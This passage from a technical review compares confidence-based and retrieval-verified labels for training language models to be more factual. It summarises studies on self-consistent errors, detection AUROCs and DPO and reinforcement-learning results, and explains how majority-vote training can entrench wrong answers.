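Findeis, Weers and colleagues (2025), in *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?*, measured pair accuracy for a judge that reads both responses at once. GPT-4o mini wrote two long factual responses to each prompt, and the team inserted errors into one of them, so they knew the correct label without checking every claim.

GPT-4o picked the response without inserted errors 63% of the time when a simple prompt asked it for the better text. This rose to 81% when it could use a fact-checking tool based on web search. With a more detailed prompt that told it to write its own response first for comparison, GPT-4o was right 78% of the time without search and 80% with it. Human annotators judging the same pairs were right about 77% of the time when they didn't call a tie.

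The jump from 63% to 78% is encouraging for reference-free labels, since it required no documents. It suggests that GPT-4o could recognise many of the errors but missed them when the prompt was vague. Writing a response first also gives the judge something to compare the claims with, much as resampling does.

The test was easier than real labelling because GPT-4o hadn't written the responses, and there was no particular reason to expect it to accept the inserted errors as true. A model that labels its own biographies has to find its own errors, and it may repeat some of them every time it writes a given biography.

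### Errors that the model repeats in every sample

If a model gives 1953 as Yo-Yo Ma's birth year in all 20 samples, a label based on agreement treats that wrong answer as certain, and drawing more samples won't help.

In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) compare a model's greedy answer with 15 more samples drawn at a temperature of 0.5. They call a wrong greedy answer a self-consistent error if all 15 samples have the same meaning as that answer, and an inconsistent error if any sample differs. Two answers count as the same if a smaller language model classifies each as implying the other.

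The low temperature makes repeated answers more likely than at 1.0, the temperature Tian and colleagues used to sample their biographies. So the definition probably includes some errors that would vary a little across the samples used for a factuality label.

The team counted both kinds of error on trivia and science questions in nine models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families, with 1 to 72 billion parameters. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors but about as many self-consistent ones, or slightly more, so self-consistent errors made up a larger share of their total errors.

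The paper then measured how well several signals separate each kind of error from correct answers. These are the AUROCs for Llama-3.1-8B:

| Signal | Science, self-consistent errors | Science, other errors | Trivia, self-consistent errors | Trivia, other errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.46 | 0.88 | 0.52 | 0.92 |
| P(True) | 0.63 | 0.76 | 0.68 | 0.80 |
| Token probability | 0.63 | 0.82 | 0.62 | 0.85 |

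Semantic entropy performs much worse on errors that a model repeats consistently, almost by definition. An error that never varies has an entropy near zero, so a correct answer can at best tie with it, and any correct answer that varies will score worse. P(True) also becomes less accurate on these errors, which is more informative because its definition doesn't require this. When a model always gives the same wrong answer, it also tends to rate that answer as true when asked. P(True) still did better than chance on these errors in all four models tested, with AUROCs from 0.53 to 0.75.

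This may explain why agreement did so well on older models and so poorly in the tests by Meyer's team. The AUROC over all errors is roughly the average of the AUROCs for the two kinds of error, weighted by how common each kind is. With the science figures above, semantic entropy scores about 0.80 and P(True) about 0.73 if 20% of errors are self-consistent. If 60% are self-consistent, semantic entropy falls to 0.63 and P(True) only to 0.68. The two are equal when self-consistent errors are about 41% of the total.

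In the trivia test by Meyer and colleagues, DeepSeek Flash repeated four of its nine errors in all three further samples, and Claude Sonnet 5 repeated two of its eight. One of the repeated errors was about where the ambulance originated. Three samples are too few to show that an error never varies, so the true share of such errors could be lower for both models.

Strong models show the same pattern on reasoning tests. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) sampled five answers to each question of a law school admission test. Frontier models gave the same answer all five times on 89% to 97% of questions, and the few they got wrong were usually wrong all five times. Small models were unanimous on only 35% to 45%. As models improve, agreement among samples becomes less useful for finding errors because the samples disagree less often.

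### Does reasoning make errors more consistent?

Written reasoning may be one cause. Althoubi tested this on Qwen3 models with 8 and 32 billion parameters, which can reason before they answer or answer directly using the same weights. The measure was the probability that two wrong answers to the same problem match:

$$C = \sum_a \frac{n_a\,(n_a - 1)}{n\,(n-1)}$$

where $n$ is the number of wrong samples and $n_a$ is the number that give the wrong answer $a$. If four of eight samples are wrong and three of those four agree, $C$ is (3 × 2) / (4 × 3) = 0.5.

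Turning reasoning on raised this probability in all ten comparisons, across two model sizes and five datasets. For the 8-billion-parameter model, it rose from 0.38 to 0.51 on a set of 500 mathematics problems and from 0.65 to 0.77 on GPQA. The pattern held when Althoubi compared only problems that the model got wrong at least twice in both modes, so the increase didn't occur because the model got only the hardest problems wrong when reasoning.

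With reasoning, the share of problems on which fewer than half the samples were correct also fell, from 37% to 14%. A developer who turns reasoning on would therefore have fewer wrong answers to catch, but the remaining ones would look more reliable than before.

In the 8-billion-parameter model, answers with a higher log probability were more likely to be correct when reasoning was off, but more likely to be wrong when it was on. A label based on this measure of token certainty could therefore start favoring wrong answers when the developer turns reasoning on.

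Some of the multiple-choice questions required factual knowledge, but the open-ended problems were all mathematics. So it isn't clear that reasoning would make a model repeat a wrong birth year more often when it has to recall the year without options.

Some agreement on wrong answers is also statistically expected. *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* (2026) compared real samples with several statistical baselines on hard mathematics and science questions. For the open-weight models, the baselines predicted about as much agreement on wrong majority answers as the samples showed. A label will reward the wrong answer whether the model has learned a misconception or only mildly prefers one bad guess to others, but drawing more samples has much chance of revealing doubt only in the second case.

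### Confident errors about facts the model knows

A model can also be confident and wrong about something it usually gets right. To find these errors, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, started with trivia questions that a model answered correctly with greedy decoding and across repeated samples. They then asked the same questions in different settings. In one, a child asks for help with a school project. In another, a student answers questions from a cleverer student, and the prompt contains a few spelling mistakes.

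The new settings caused some wrong answers. To decide which of these were confident, the team chose the certainty threshold that best separated them from an equal number of correct answers. Between 10% and 40% of the wrong answers were above the threshold across three measures of certainty: the probability of the answer's first token, the gap between the two most likely tokens, and semantic entropy.

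Chat models were more confident in their errors than base models were. About 20% of errors had a first-token probability of at least 0.5 in the base Mistral-7B model and at least 0.9 in its instruction-tuned version. Gemma-2-27B was at least as confident in its errors as the 9-billion-parameter version.

The confident errors fell on the same questions in both settings more often than chance would predict. For Llama-3.1-8B on TriviaQA, 27% of the questions with a confident error in either setting had one in both. Random sets of errors of the same size would have overlapped by less than 4%.

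A follow-up, *HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025), found that these errors made up 9% to 43% of hallucinations on facts the model knew. To check whether the models had the knowledge, the team shifted their internal activations in a direction meant to produce correct answers. This removed up to 22% of the errors on facts classed as known, but less than 8% of those on other facts.

Labels based on the token probabilities of the original response are likely to miss these errors, because the model assigned the wrong tokens high probability. Resampling has a better chance of catching them, because the model answers a question about each claim in a new prompt. A model that wrote 1953 in a biography might well answer 1955 when asked directly.

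Whether a label catches the error depends on how it scores the claim. A label that counts only the answers matching the claim gives 1953 a low score. P(True) could also catch the error, unless including "1953" in the prompt makes the model repeat the mistake. Tian and colleagues' labels would miss it because they ignore the claim.

### Retrieved documents give wrong labels too

Checking claims against documents would catch a repeated error like 1953, since Ma's Wikipedia article gives the right year. But labels verified by retrieval also contain errors, so they shouldn't be treated as the truth.

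*FLAME* (2024) compared six versions of an automatic checker with people's counts of the errors in each response. It used Kendall's rank correlation, the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The best version, which checked atomic claims against ten retrieved passages, reached 0.34. The worst, which checked whole sentences against five passages, reached 0.20. If there are no ties, the two versions agreed with people on the order of 67% and 60% of pairs.

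That is about as good as the calculated accuracy of a confidence label. The comparison is loose because the FLAME figures come from ranking responses to different prompts by their number of errors, and because the best checker was a small Llama model that any current model would beat.

Stronger models still make serious mistakes when they check claims. Meyer and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 check the 100 biographical claims against up to 30,000 characters of each person's Wikipedia article. It marked 20 as contradicted, but when the team read those 20, they found that 15 were either supported by the article or impossible to decide from it.

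A response's measured precision depends heavily on how the checker treats claims for which it finds no clear evidence. *FactReasoner* (2025) ran several checkers on the same responses, which Granite 3.0, an 8-billion-parameter IBM model, wrote about books. The checkers used Google Search results as evidence. Average precision was 0.72 with a FActScore-style checker and 0.38 with one called FactVerify, which left 13 of about 22 claims per response undecided. A checker that was equally strict with every response would still rank them correctly, but in practice strictness most lowers the scores of responses about little-documented details, even when the details are true.

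A label can be poor even when every claim is judged correctly. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) found that FactGRPO, a retrieval-based training reward, gave true but irrelevant claims the same reward as relevant ones. Another reward, KnowRL, looked up Wikipedia pages by title, which failed whenever the prompt was a question and had no title to look up. Reference-free labels avoid this failure because they don't use lookups, but averaging confidence scores rewards irrelevant claims in the same way as FactGRPO.

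Errors in the reference also make confidence look worse than it is. Suppose a share $a$ of the claims marked false are really true, a share $b$ of those marked true are really false, and these mistakes have nothing to do with the model's confidence. Then

$$\text{measured AUROC} = 0.5 + (1 - a - b)\,(\text{true AUROC} - 0.5)$$

If a quarter of the claims marked false are true and the other verdicts are right, an actual AUROC of 0.80 is measured as 0.725. Bouchard and colleagues used only automatic grades for their long-form results, so their scores may well separate true from false claims better than the table suggests.

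The same problem would affect a comparison of confidence labels with retrieval-verified labels. If each picked the better response 70% of the time and their mistakes were independent, they would agree on 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of pairs. Someone who treated the retrieval-verified labels as correct would conclude that the confidence labels were hardly better than guessing. A fair test needs pairs that people have checked claim by claim, with both responses written by the model that labels them.

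## What happens when a model is trained on these labels?

Labels that pick the better response only 60% or 70% of the time can still improve a model, because training averages over thousands of pairs and random mistakes partly cancel out. In tests by Tian and colleagues, training on confidence labels usually raised precision about half as much as training on retrieval-verified labels. On biographies, confidence labels also reduced the number of correct facts the model gave, while retrieval-verified labels increased it.

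### Biographies and medical answers

The tests used Llama-1-7B and Llama-2-7B, both from 2023. Each model first trains on all the sampled responses, good and bad. This version is a fair baseline because it has trained on the same text as the final model, but without preference labels. DPO then trains it further, using preference labels from Wikipedia checks, maximum confidence or expected confidence. The table gives average counts per response for 125 people and 100 medical conditions that were not in the training data.

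| Model and labels | Biographies: correct | Incorrect | Precision | Medical: correct | Incorrect | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-1, baseline | 13.5 | 6.5 | 0.696 | 10.0 | 6.9 | 0.600 |
| Llama-1, retrieval | 14.5 | 3.7 | 0.812 | 12.6 | 4.2 | 0.746 |
| Llama-1, maximum confidence | 9.7 | 2.4 | 0.819 | 11.5 | 5.6 | 0.668 |
| Llama-1, expected confidence | 10.8 | 3.3 | 0.790 | 11.5 | 6.6 | 0.641 |
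| Llama-2, baseline | 13.5 | 6.5 | 0.687 | 10.7 | 6.2 | 0.627 |
| Llama-2, retrieval | 19.3 | 2.8 | 0.880 | 13.3 | 3.0 | 0.809 |
| Llama-2, maximum confidence | 11.7 | 3.5 | 0.783 | 12.9 | 5.3 | 0.706 |
| Llama-2, expected confidence | 12.7 | 3.7 | 0.797 | 12.8 | 5.2 | 0.710 |

On Llama-2 biographies, training on the two types of confidence labels achieves 50% and 57% of the precision gain from training on retrieval-based labels. On medical answers, the share is 43% to 46% for Llama-2 and 28% to 47% for Llama-1.

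Llama-1 biographies are the exception, with scores of 0.819 for maximum confidence and 0.812 for retrieval. This gap is about half its standard error, even if we treat every claim as independent. The retrieval-trained model also gives nearly five more correct facts per biography, so the result does not clearly favor confidence labels.

These numbers come from the version published at ICLR, a machine learning conference. In their 2023 preprint, Tian and colleagues reported different ones, based on 59 people and 50 medical conditions. In that version, precision on Llama-2 biographies rose from 0.701 to 0.895 with retrieval and to 0.846 with maximum confidence, 75% of the retrieval gain. The ICLR figures are less favorable to confidence labels, but they are based on about twice as many test topics.

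### The headline figures

The abstract of the ICLR version announces that factual error rates fell by 53% on biographies and 50% on medical questions. Both figures belong to the model trained on retrieval-verified labels. They also compare it with Llama-2-Chat, the version of Llama-2 that Meta had trained on human preferences, and not with the baseline in the table. The precision figures give these reductions in error rate for Llama-2:

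| Labels | Biographies, against chat model | Medical, against chat model | Biographies, against baseline | Medical, against baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | 47% | 50% | 62% | 49% |
| Maximum confidence | 4% | 23% | 31% | 21% |
| Expected confidence | 10% | 24% | 35% | 22% |

The chat model's error rate on biographies is 22.6% and the retrieval-trained model's is 12.0%, a reduction of 47%. The abstract reports a 53% reduction. Since 12.0 is 53% of 22.6, the abstract may give the share of the error rate that remained instead of the share that training removed.

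On biographies, the model trained on maximum-confidence labels is barely more precise than an ordinary chat model. It gives only 11.7 correct facts per biography, compared with the chat model's 21.4, so many readers would prefer the chat model.

Tian and colleagues also trained the chat model itself on their labels, with smaller gains. Precision on biographies rose from 0.774 to 0.821 with retrieval, 0.795 with maximum confidence and 0.784 with expected confidence. On medical answers, it rose from 0.619 to 0.667 with retrieval, 0.627 with maximum confidence and 0.639 with expected confidence. DoLa, a decoding method that compares the model's layers during generation and needs no preference training, reached 0.793 on biographies, about the same as maximum confidence.

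Training on retrieval-verified labels from a different subject worked about as well as training on confidence labels from the subject being tested. The chat model reached a precision of 0.796 on biographies after training on medical labels, and 0.635 on medical answers after training on biography labels. Medical labels contain no information about the people in the biographies, so the gain presumably came from some general habit, such as leaving out details that might be wrong.

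### Correct facts disappear along with the errors

With maximum confidence, Llama-1's biographies contain 3.8 fewer correct facts and 4.1 fewer incorrect ones, a loss of 0.92 correct facts for each error removed. With expected confidence, the ratio is 0.83. Llama-2 has better (lower) ratios, 0.58 for maximum confidence and 0.28 for expected confidence. These are net changes, since the trained model may also state facts that the baseline left out.

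Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how the text will be used. A reader who can't check the text might gladly give up one true detail to avoid one false one, but someone who plans to verify it anyway would probably prefer the longer version.

In medical answers, training on confidence labels raised the number of correct facts and lowered the number of errors for both models. Correct facts may have increased partly because a question about the symptoms of a stroke gives the model less freedom to skip topics than a biography does.

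### Does the test favour retrieval?

The retrieval-verified labels have an advantage in this comparison, because FActScore both produced them and measured the results. A model could learn to write claims that the checker happens to accept. To test for this, Tian and colleagues had people check 25 responses from the Llama-1 baseline and 25 from the retrieval-trained model in each subject.

On biographies, human evaluators found a gain of 26 percentage points and FActScore showed 25, so the improvement looks real. On medical answers, the evaluators found 18 points and FActScore showed 27, so retrieval's lead on medical questions could be smaller than it appears. The evaluators did not check the confidence-trained models, but GPT-4's error counts covered those models and closely followed FActScore's.

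The more recent *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* scored the outputs of several training methods under each other's rewards. FactGRPO, which trains on a retrieval-based reward, scored much higher than the untrained model on its own reward but significantly worse on those of three other methods, FLAME, FactAlign and KnowRL. The model trained with FLAME scored slightly below the untrained model even on FLAME's own reward. Training with retrieval-based verification therefore doesn't guarantee more factual outputs, and a fair comparison with confidence labels needs a checker that neither method trained on.

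### Fluency

The models trained on confidence labels scored highest on fluency. Tian and colleagues had GPT-4 compare 100 samples from each method with the baseline. GPT-4 rated the expected-confidence model as more fluent than the baseline 80% of the time, the maximum-confidence model 75%, the retrieval-trained model 33%, and DoLa 16%. No people judged fluency, and shorter texts with fewer details may simply read more smoothly.

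In the preprint, Tian and colleagues say that both the retrieval-trained and the confidence-trained models wrote more directly and less conversationally than before this training. The models used simpler sentences, and some of their biographies listed accurate facts out of chronological order.

The trained models can still make factual errors in plain sentences. In one sample, the maximum-confidence model correctly gives the film director Greta Gerwig's birthplace as Sacramento and her birth year as 1983. But it dates her film *Lady Bird* to 2012 instead of 2017, and credits her with the title role in a film about Jackie Kennedy, which Natalie Portman played. The retrieval-trained model wrongly credits Gerwig with an Oscar nomination for acting in *Lady Bird*, which she directed but did not appear in.

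### Training on P(True)

Zhang and colleagues trained the same two Llama models on P(True) labels and tried to reproduce the maximum-confidence result for comparison. Their figures for biographies are averages over three runs:

| Labels | Llama-1: correct | Incorrect | FActScore | Llama-2: correct | Incorrect | FActScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.7 | 16.9 | 30.7% | 8.8 | 12.7 | 40.5% |
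| Maximum confidence | 11.0 | 21.3 | 30.9% | 12.6 | 16.2 | 42.7% |
| P(True), untrained judge | 6.2 | 13.2 | 31.3% | 8.5 | 11.2 | 42.7% |
| P(True), tuned judge | 8.5 | 13.5 | 38.3% | 12.1 | 14.4 | 46.5% |

In the reproduction, maximum confidence raised Llama-1's FActScore by only 0.2 points, compared with the 12 points that Tian and colleagues reported. The biographies also became longer instead of shorter, with more correct facts and more errors.

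Zhang and colleagues suggest that they had too few training prompts, since their prompts covered 50 people and those of Tian and colleagues covered 288. The number of pairs was similar, but pairs about the same person repeat much of the same information. This explanation is plausible but incomplete. Labels from the tuned judge added 7.6 points on Llama-1 with the same 50 people, so better labels seem to matter more when the prompts cover so few people.

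The test was also much harder. Llama-1 started at 31% here, compared with 70% in the other study. That study's test set consisted of well-known people, for whom agreement is probably a better guide.

Training on labels from untrained P(True) shortened biographies, as maximum confidence had in the original study. On Llama-1, it removed 1.5 correct facts and 3.7 errors. Training on the tuned judge's labels worked better, increasing correct facts and reducing errors.

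On Llama-2, however, training on the tuned judge's labels increased the average number of errors from 12.7 to 14.4. The FActScore still rose because the added claims were more accurate than the old ones, so a higher FActScore doesn't always mean fewer false statements. GPT-4 nevertheless preferred the biographies from this model to those from models trained on the other two sets of labels on factuality, helpfulness, relevance and naturalness.

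### Short answers

Zhang and colleagues also tested labels based on groups of matching responses. One version, semantic equivalence, puts the largest group of responses with the same meaning in the preferred set and the rest in the rejected set. In another, universal self-consistency, GPT-3.5 picks the most consistent response, and the group around it becomes the preferred set. This second version therefore depends on GPT-3.5's judgement as well as the trained model's own confidence.

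They tested these labels on TruthfulQA but not on biographies. The benchmark counts a non-answer such as "I have no comment" as true but uninformative, so the combined score matters as well:

| Labels | Llama-1: true | True and informative | Llama-2: true | True and informative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.4% | 26.9% | 50.4% | 39.0% |
| Semantic equivalence | 33.3% | 31.8% | 44.4% | 42.3% |
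| Universal self-consistency | 41.9% | 38.8% | 44.7% | 43.8% |
| P(True), untrained judge | 42.9% | 41.5% | 44.5% | 41.1% |
| P(True), tuned judge | 47.4% | 45.8% | 55.1% | 53.4% |

Every set of labels raised the combined score. But on Llama-2, all except the tuned judge's labels lowered the share of truthful answers by about six percentage points. The combined score still rose because the share of informative answers went from 88% to between 95% and 99%. Questions that had received evasive answers now got definite ones, some true and some false. Zhang and colleagues describe the two grouping methods as consistently improving factuality, which overlooks this fall in truthfulness.

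The results were better on the multiple-choice version of the test. Training on each of the four kinds of label raised Llama-2's accuracy from 28.9% to between 40.6% and 44.1%. Accuracy was less than two points higher with the tuned judge's labels than with those from semantic equivalence.

### Newer models and reinforcement learning

In *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025, revised 2026), Li, Wang and colleagues compared reference-free and retrieval-verified training on Qwen2.5-14B, a larger model from 2024, as baselines for their own method. Some runs started from the base model, and others from a distilled version already trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model.

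Besides FActScore, the table shows results on LongFact, a set of prompts that ask for detailed factual answers. On LongFact, recall is the number of supported claims divided by 64, with a maximum of one.

| Starting model and training | FActScore | LongFact precision | LongFact recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 46.8% | 0.685 | 0.614 |
| Base, P(True) | 52.0% | 0.718 | 0.232 |
| Base, retrieval with reinforcement learning | 54.8% | 0.690 | 0.634 |
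| Distilled model | 48.7% | 0.760 | 0.403 |
| Distilled, Intuitor | 52.7% | 0.774 | 0.397 |
| Distilled, retrieval with DPO | 53.0% | 0.765 | 0.407 |
| Distilled, retrieval with reinforcement learning | 57.6% | 0.780 | 0.406 |

Training on P(True) labels achieved 65% of the FActScore gain from training on retrieval labels, but recall fell from the equivalent of about 39 supported claims per answer to about 15. When GPT-4.1 compared answers for factuality and comprehensiveness, it preferred the P(True) model's answers to the base model's only 8.6% of the time.

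P(True) did beat the retrieval reward on another test, LongWiki, whose prompts are built from Wikipedia articles. Its precision was 0.567, against 0.473 for retrieval, and its recall was only slightly lower, at 0.498 against 0.532.

Intuitor, which rewards the model's certainty about each token, avoided the loss of content. It raised the distilled model's FActScore by 4.0 points and left LongFact recall almost unchanged. This gain nearly equals that of DPO on retrieval-verified pairs, but Intuitor used fresh samples throughout training. When training with retrieval also used fresh samples, it raised the score by 8.9 points, so Intuitor achieved 45% of that gain. Confidence labels achieved a similar share on Llama-2 in 2023.

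Retrieval gives better results but takes much more time in this setting. Each training step took 1,141 seconds, including 1,056 seconds to check claims. A developer with limited computing time might accept a smaller gain per step to run many more steps.

Chen and colleagues create reference-free labels by counting similar sentences across responses. They report that training on these labels beat a strong supervised baseline by an average of 1.95 points across Phi-3 and Llama-3 models on LongFact and biographies. The lead is small, but it shows that outside supervision doesn't always produce the better model.

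### Why retrieval should choose the text but not write it

*FLAME* found that Llama-2-7B became less factual when it was trained to prefer responses written with the help of retrieval. Biographies that the model wrote with retrieved documents in its prompt had a FActScore of 55.4%, compared with 39.1% without documents. But after DPO with the retrieval-assisted biographies as the preferred responses and the unaided ones as the rejected responses, the model scored 23.5% and averaged 34.9 errors per biography.

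Using FActScore to choose among the model's own responses gave 41.6% and 20.7 errors. This is probably because the retrieved text contained facts the model had never learned, and training on it taught the model to write specific details whether or not it knew them. Confidence labels carry little risk of this, because they rank only the model's own responses.

### Why average scores reward saying less

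Both kinds of label usually average a score over the claims in a response. If a response has $n$ claims with average score $m$, adding a claim with score $s$ changes the average to

$$\frac{nm + s}{n + 1}$$

which is higher than $m$ only if $s > m$. A claim that the model is 80% sure of therefore lowers the score of a biography that averages 85%. The highest possible average goes to a biography with a single claim, the one the model is surest of. Training doesn't go that far in practice, partly because no sampled biography is that short and partly because DPO holds the model near its starting point.

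Retrieval-verified labels also use an average, but training on them increased the number of correct facts in the tests by Tian and colleagues. One likely reason is that DPO uses only the order of two responses. For example, a biography might make three claims: Yo-Yo Ma is a cellist, he was born in Paris, and he was born in 1953. With the maximum-confidence scores from the earlier worked example, the average is (1.00 + 0.80 + 0.70) / 3 = 0.83. Adding a claim about where he graduated, with a confidence of 0.60, lowers the average to 0.775, so the shorter version ranks higher whichever university the longer one names.

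With retrieval, the short version scores 2/3 because the year is wrong. If the model adds Harvard, which it names in 60% of samples, the score rises to 3/4 and the longer version is preferred. If it adds Juilliard, the score falls to 2/4 and the shorter version is preferred. So the longer version is preferred in 60% of the pairs with retrieval and in none with maximum confidence.

The same holds for any biography that already contains both true and false claims. Adding a true claim raises the biography's retrieval score, and adding a false one lowers it. If the model gets a subject right more than half the time, the biography that includes it is therefore preferred in most pairs. A confidence label instead penalises every subject below the biography's average, which can be far above 50%.

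Reinforcement learning also uses the size of the scores, which removes this advantage. In the example, the longer version's expected retrieval score is 0.6 × 3/4 + 0.4 × 2/4 = 0.65, slightly below the shorter version's 0.67. Li and colleagues' results are mixed. Their retrieval reward cut the base model's recall on LongWiki from 0.661 to 0.532 but raised it slightly on LongFact.

An average doesn't prevent longer responses either, because the score stays the same if the added claims are as certain as the existing ones. Responses can therefore get longer during training, as they did when Zhang and colleagues reproduced the maximum-confidence labels.

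### Paying for content

Several teams have changed the reward so that it no longer favors short answers by default. When Li and colleagues added the number of claims to their retrieval reward, the distilled model's LongFact recall was 0.652, compared with 0.406 without that addition. Its precision was lower, with a FActScore of 53.9% compared with 57.6%. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) describes a retrieval-based reward with extra terms for detail and relevance, which serve the same purpose.

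*Think Through Uncertainty* (2026) replaces the average with a sum:

$$r(y) = \sum_{k=1}^{N} (z_k - \epsilon)$$

where $z_k$ is 1 if claim $k$ is correct and 0 if it is not, and $\epsilon$ is a fixed cost per claim. A claim with probability $p$ of being correct adds $p - \epsilon$ on average, whatever else the response contains. If $\epsilon$ is 0.5, the claim at 80% adds 0.3 instead of lowering the score. With no cost at all, even a wild guess would add something, and the model would learn to pad its answers.

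A developer could use the same formula for reference-free labels by replacing $z_k$ with the model's confidence. Calibration would then matter more than for a plain average, because adding 0.1 to every confidence doesn't change the order of two averages but does raise a sum more for the response with more claims.

Mixing in other training data is another option, and *FLAME* shows its limits. With Llama-2-70B, DPO on retrieval-verified factuality pairs alone reduced errors per biography from 26.8 to 23.9, but also reduced correct facts from 21.1 to 19.8. Adding pairs that reward following instructions well raised correct facts to 23.7, but errors rose to 30.3 and the FActScore ended at 44.9%, almost the same as at the start. The mixture reached 47.9% only after the team also changed the earlier training stage, so that the model learned factual answers from its own text instead of from human-written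 answers. Those biographies had 25.9 correct facts and 28.5 errors, both higher than at the start.

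## Does training on the labels entrench the model's misconceptions?

If a model assigns high confidence to the false claim that Yo-Yo Ma was born in 1953, labels based on its own confidence can't correct the error. Training on those labels could leave the error in place while removing less certain ones, make the model produce it more often, or cause new errors on facts the model used to get right.

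Simple arithmetic shows that errors the model is unsure about disappear first, and that a wrong answer it already favors tends to become more likely. The experiments in which damage spread are mostly long training runs on mathematics problems, with labels that changed as the model did.

### One question with a wrong majority

Suppose a model answers 1953 in 60% of samples and 1955 in the other 40%. In majority-vote training, a developer samples a group of answers, gives a reward of 1 to those that match the most common answer and 0 to the rest, and uses reinforcement learning to raise the average reward. A KL-divergence penalty of strength $\beta$ keeps the model close to a reference copy.

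The best trade-off between reward and penalty has the same form as the solution behind DPO: multiply each answer's reference probability by $\exp(\text{reward}/\beta)$ and rescale. If the majority answer starts with probability $p$, it ends with

$$p' = \frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{p\,e^{1/\beta} + (1-p)}$$

With $\beta = 0.5$, the factor $e^{1/\beta}$ is 7.39, so the wrong answer, 1953, rises from 0.60 to 4.43 / (4.43 + 0.40) = 0.92, and 1955 falls from 0.40 to 0.08. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) derive this formula in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* The formula has no term for whether an answer is correct, so a correct answer that started at 0.60 would also rise to 0.92. With a stronger penalty, $\beta = 1$, the wrong answer would rise only to 0.80.

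In *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth*, Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025) state the matching result as a proposition called "Model Collapse". Under a majority-vote reward, the probability of the model's most likely answer converges to 1 during training, even if that answer is wrong. If a penalty keeps the model close to a fixed copy of itself, however, the probability in this example would stop at 0.92. It would reach 1 only if the penalty were negligible or the copy were updated along with the model.

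He and colleagues prove the version with a moving reference, in which each round starts from the model that the last one produced. If every round reached its optimum, the odds of 1953 against 1955 would grow by a factor of 7.39 each time:

| Completed rounds | Probability of 1953 | Probability of 1955 | Chance that 20 samples all give 1953 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.600 | 0.400 | below 0.01% |
| 1 | 0.917 | 0.083 | 18% |
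| 2 | 0.988 | 0.012 | 78% |
| 3 | 0.998 | 0.002 | 97% |

At the start, 20 samples would almost certainly reveal the model's uncertainty about the year. After two rounds they probably wouldn't, so checking whether the samples agree would no longer detect the error. Real updates go only part of the way to each optimum, and the proof assumes that the majority answer never changes. *PowerFlow* (2026) reaches the same limit for exact updates, but it also ignores random variation in sampling.

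The KL penalty does little to protect a single fact in a long text. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) points out that the penalty adds up over all tokens, while a majority-vote reward depends only on the final answer. The model can therefore earn the reward with the smallest penalty by changing the answer and leaving the rest of the text alone. Raising the probability of "1953" from 0.60 to 0.92 adds 0.26 to the KL divergence, whether the surrounding text has ten tokens or 200.

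### Luck in the first votes

The most common answer in a small group of samples isn't always the model's most likely answer. With 20 samples from the starting model, 1955 wins the vote outright 13% of the time and ties 12% of the time. If 1955 wins the first vote, the formula raises its probability from 0.40 to 0.83, and it will probably keep winning. If it loses, its probability drops to 0.08, and the chance that it even ties the next vote is about one in a million.

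*SIMIT* (2026), a paper on models that process images and text, gives a lower bound on the chance that the leading answer never changes. If an answer starts with more than half the probability and wins more than half the votes in one round with probability $1-b$, it keeps the lead for $T$ rounds with probability at least $(1-b)^T$. For the answer 1953, with 20 samples, $1-b$ is 0.76, and the bound falls to 6% after ten rounds. The true chance is much higher, because every win makes the next one more likely.

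Hwang, Park and colleagues (2026) observed this in real training in *The Race Is Decided Early!*. They trained three models by majority vote on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects, and counted a question as decided when one answer reached a probability of 95%. In the runs they continued for 300 steps, the leading answer did not change afterwards on any of the 1,792 decided questions. On hard questions, the answer that reached 95% was often wrong.

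They also derived the odds of an upset. In the simplest case, with a separate adjustable score for each answer,

$$P(\text{runner-up wins}) \approx \Phi\!\left(-\frac{\zeta_0}{\bar\sigma\sqrt{\eta}}\right)$$

- $\zeta_0$ is the logarithm of the ratio between the two leading probabilities, which is 0.41 for 0.60 against 0.40.
- $\eta$ is the effective size of each training step.
- $\bar\sigma$ measures the noise that the votes accumulate during training.
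- $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard bell curve.

In one of their simulations, the runner-up won 30% of the time. By this formula, steps a quarter of the size would cut that to about 15%. Training with smaller steps therefore makes the initial favorite more likely to win, even if it is a misconception.

In a real network, answers share parameters, so lowering the probability of an unpopular third answer can also lower that of one of the two leading answers. Which of the two it lowers depends on how the network represents the answers, not on which one is true. When Hwang and colleagues accounted for this effect, they could predict before training began which answer the model would settle on for each question, and their predictions were more accurate than those of a statistical model fitted to the outcomes.

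### Errors that never vary

If the model wrongly answers 1953 every time, majority-vote training on that question neither corrects nor strengthens the error, because all samples earn the same reward and none does better than average. The same applies to a pair of biographies that both say 1953, since the claim adds the same amount to both scores.

The penalty on each minority sample is greatest just before the samples become unanimous. GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a common reinforcement learning algorithm, rescales the rewards within each group as Intuitor does. If a share $v$ of the samples matches the majority, each of them gets $\sqrt{(1-v)/v}$ and each of the others gets $-\sqrt{v/(1-v)}$. When 12 of 20 samples give 1953, those values are 0.82 and −1.22. When 19 do, they are 0.23 and −4.36, so the last sample with the right year is penalized far more than any other sample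 is rewarded. *JURY-RL* (2026) attributes the loss of variety in majority-vote training to this imbalance.

Only some confidence labels for biographies favor the majority year, 1953. Labels that count how many samples match the claim favor it, while P(True) may favor either year. The question-based labels of Tian and colleagues give neither year an advantage, though they can reward a biography for mentioning the birth year at all.

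### A biography with 20 possible claims

In long responses, training can also change which errors remain without changing what the model would answer to any question. Suppose a model could make 20 claims about a person:

| | True | False |
|---|---|---|
| Held confidently | 8 | 2 |
| Held weakly | 4 | 6 |

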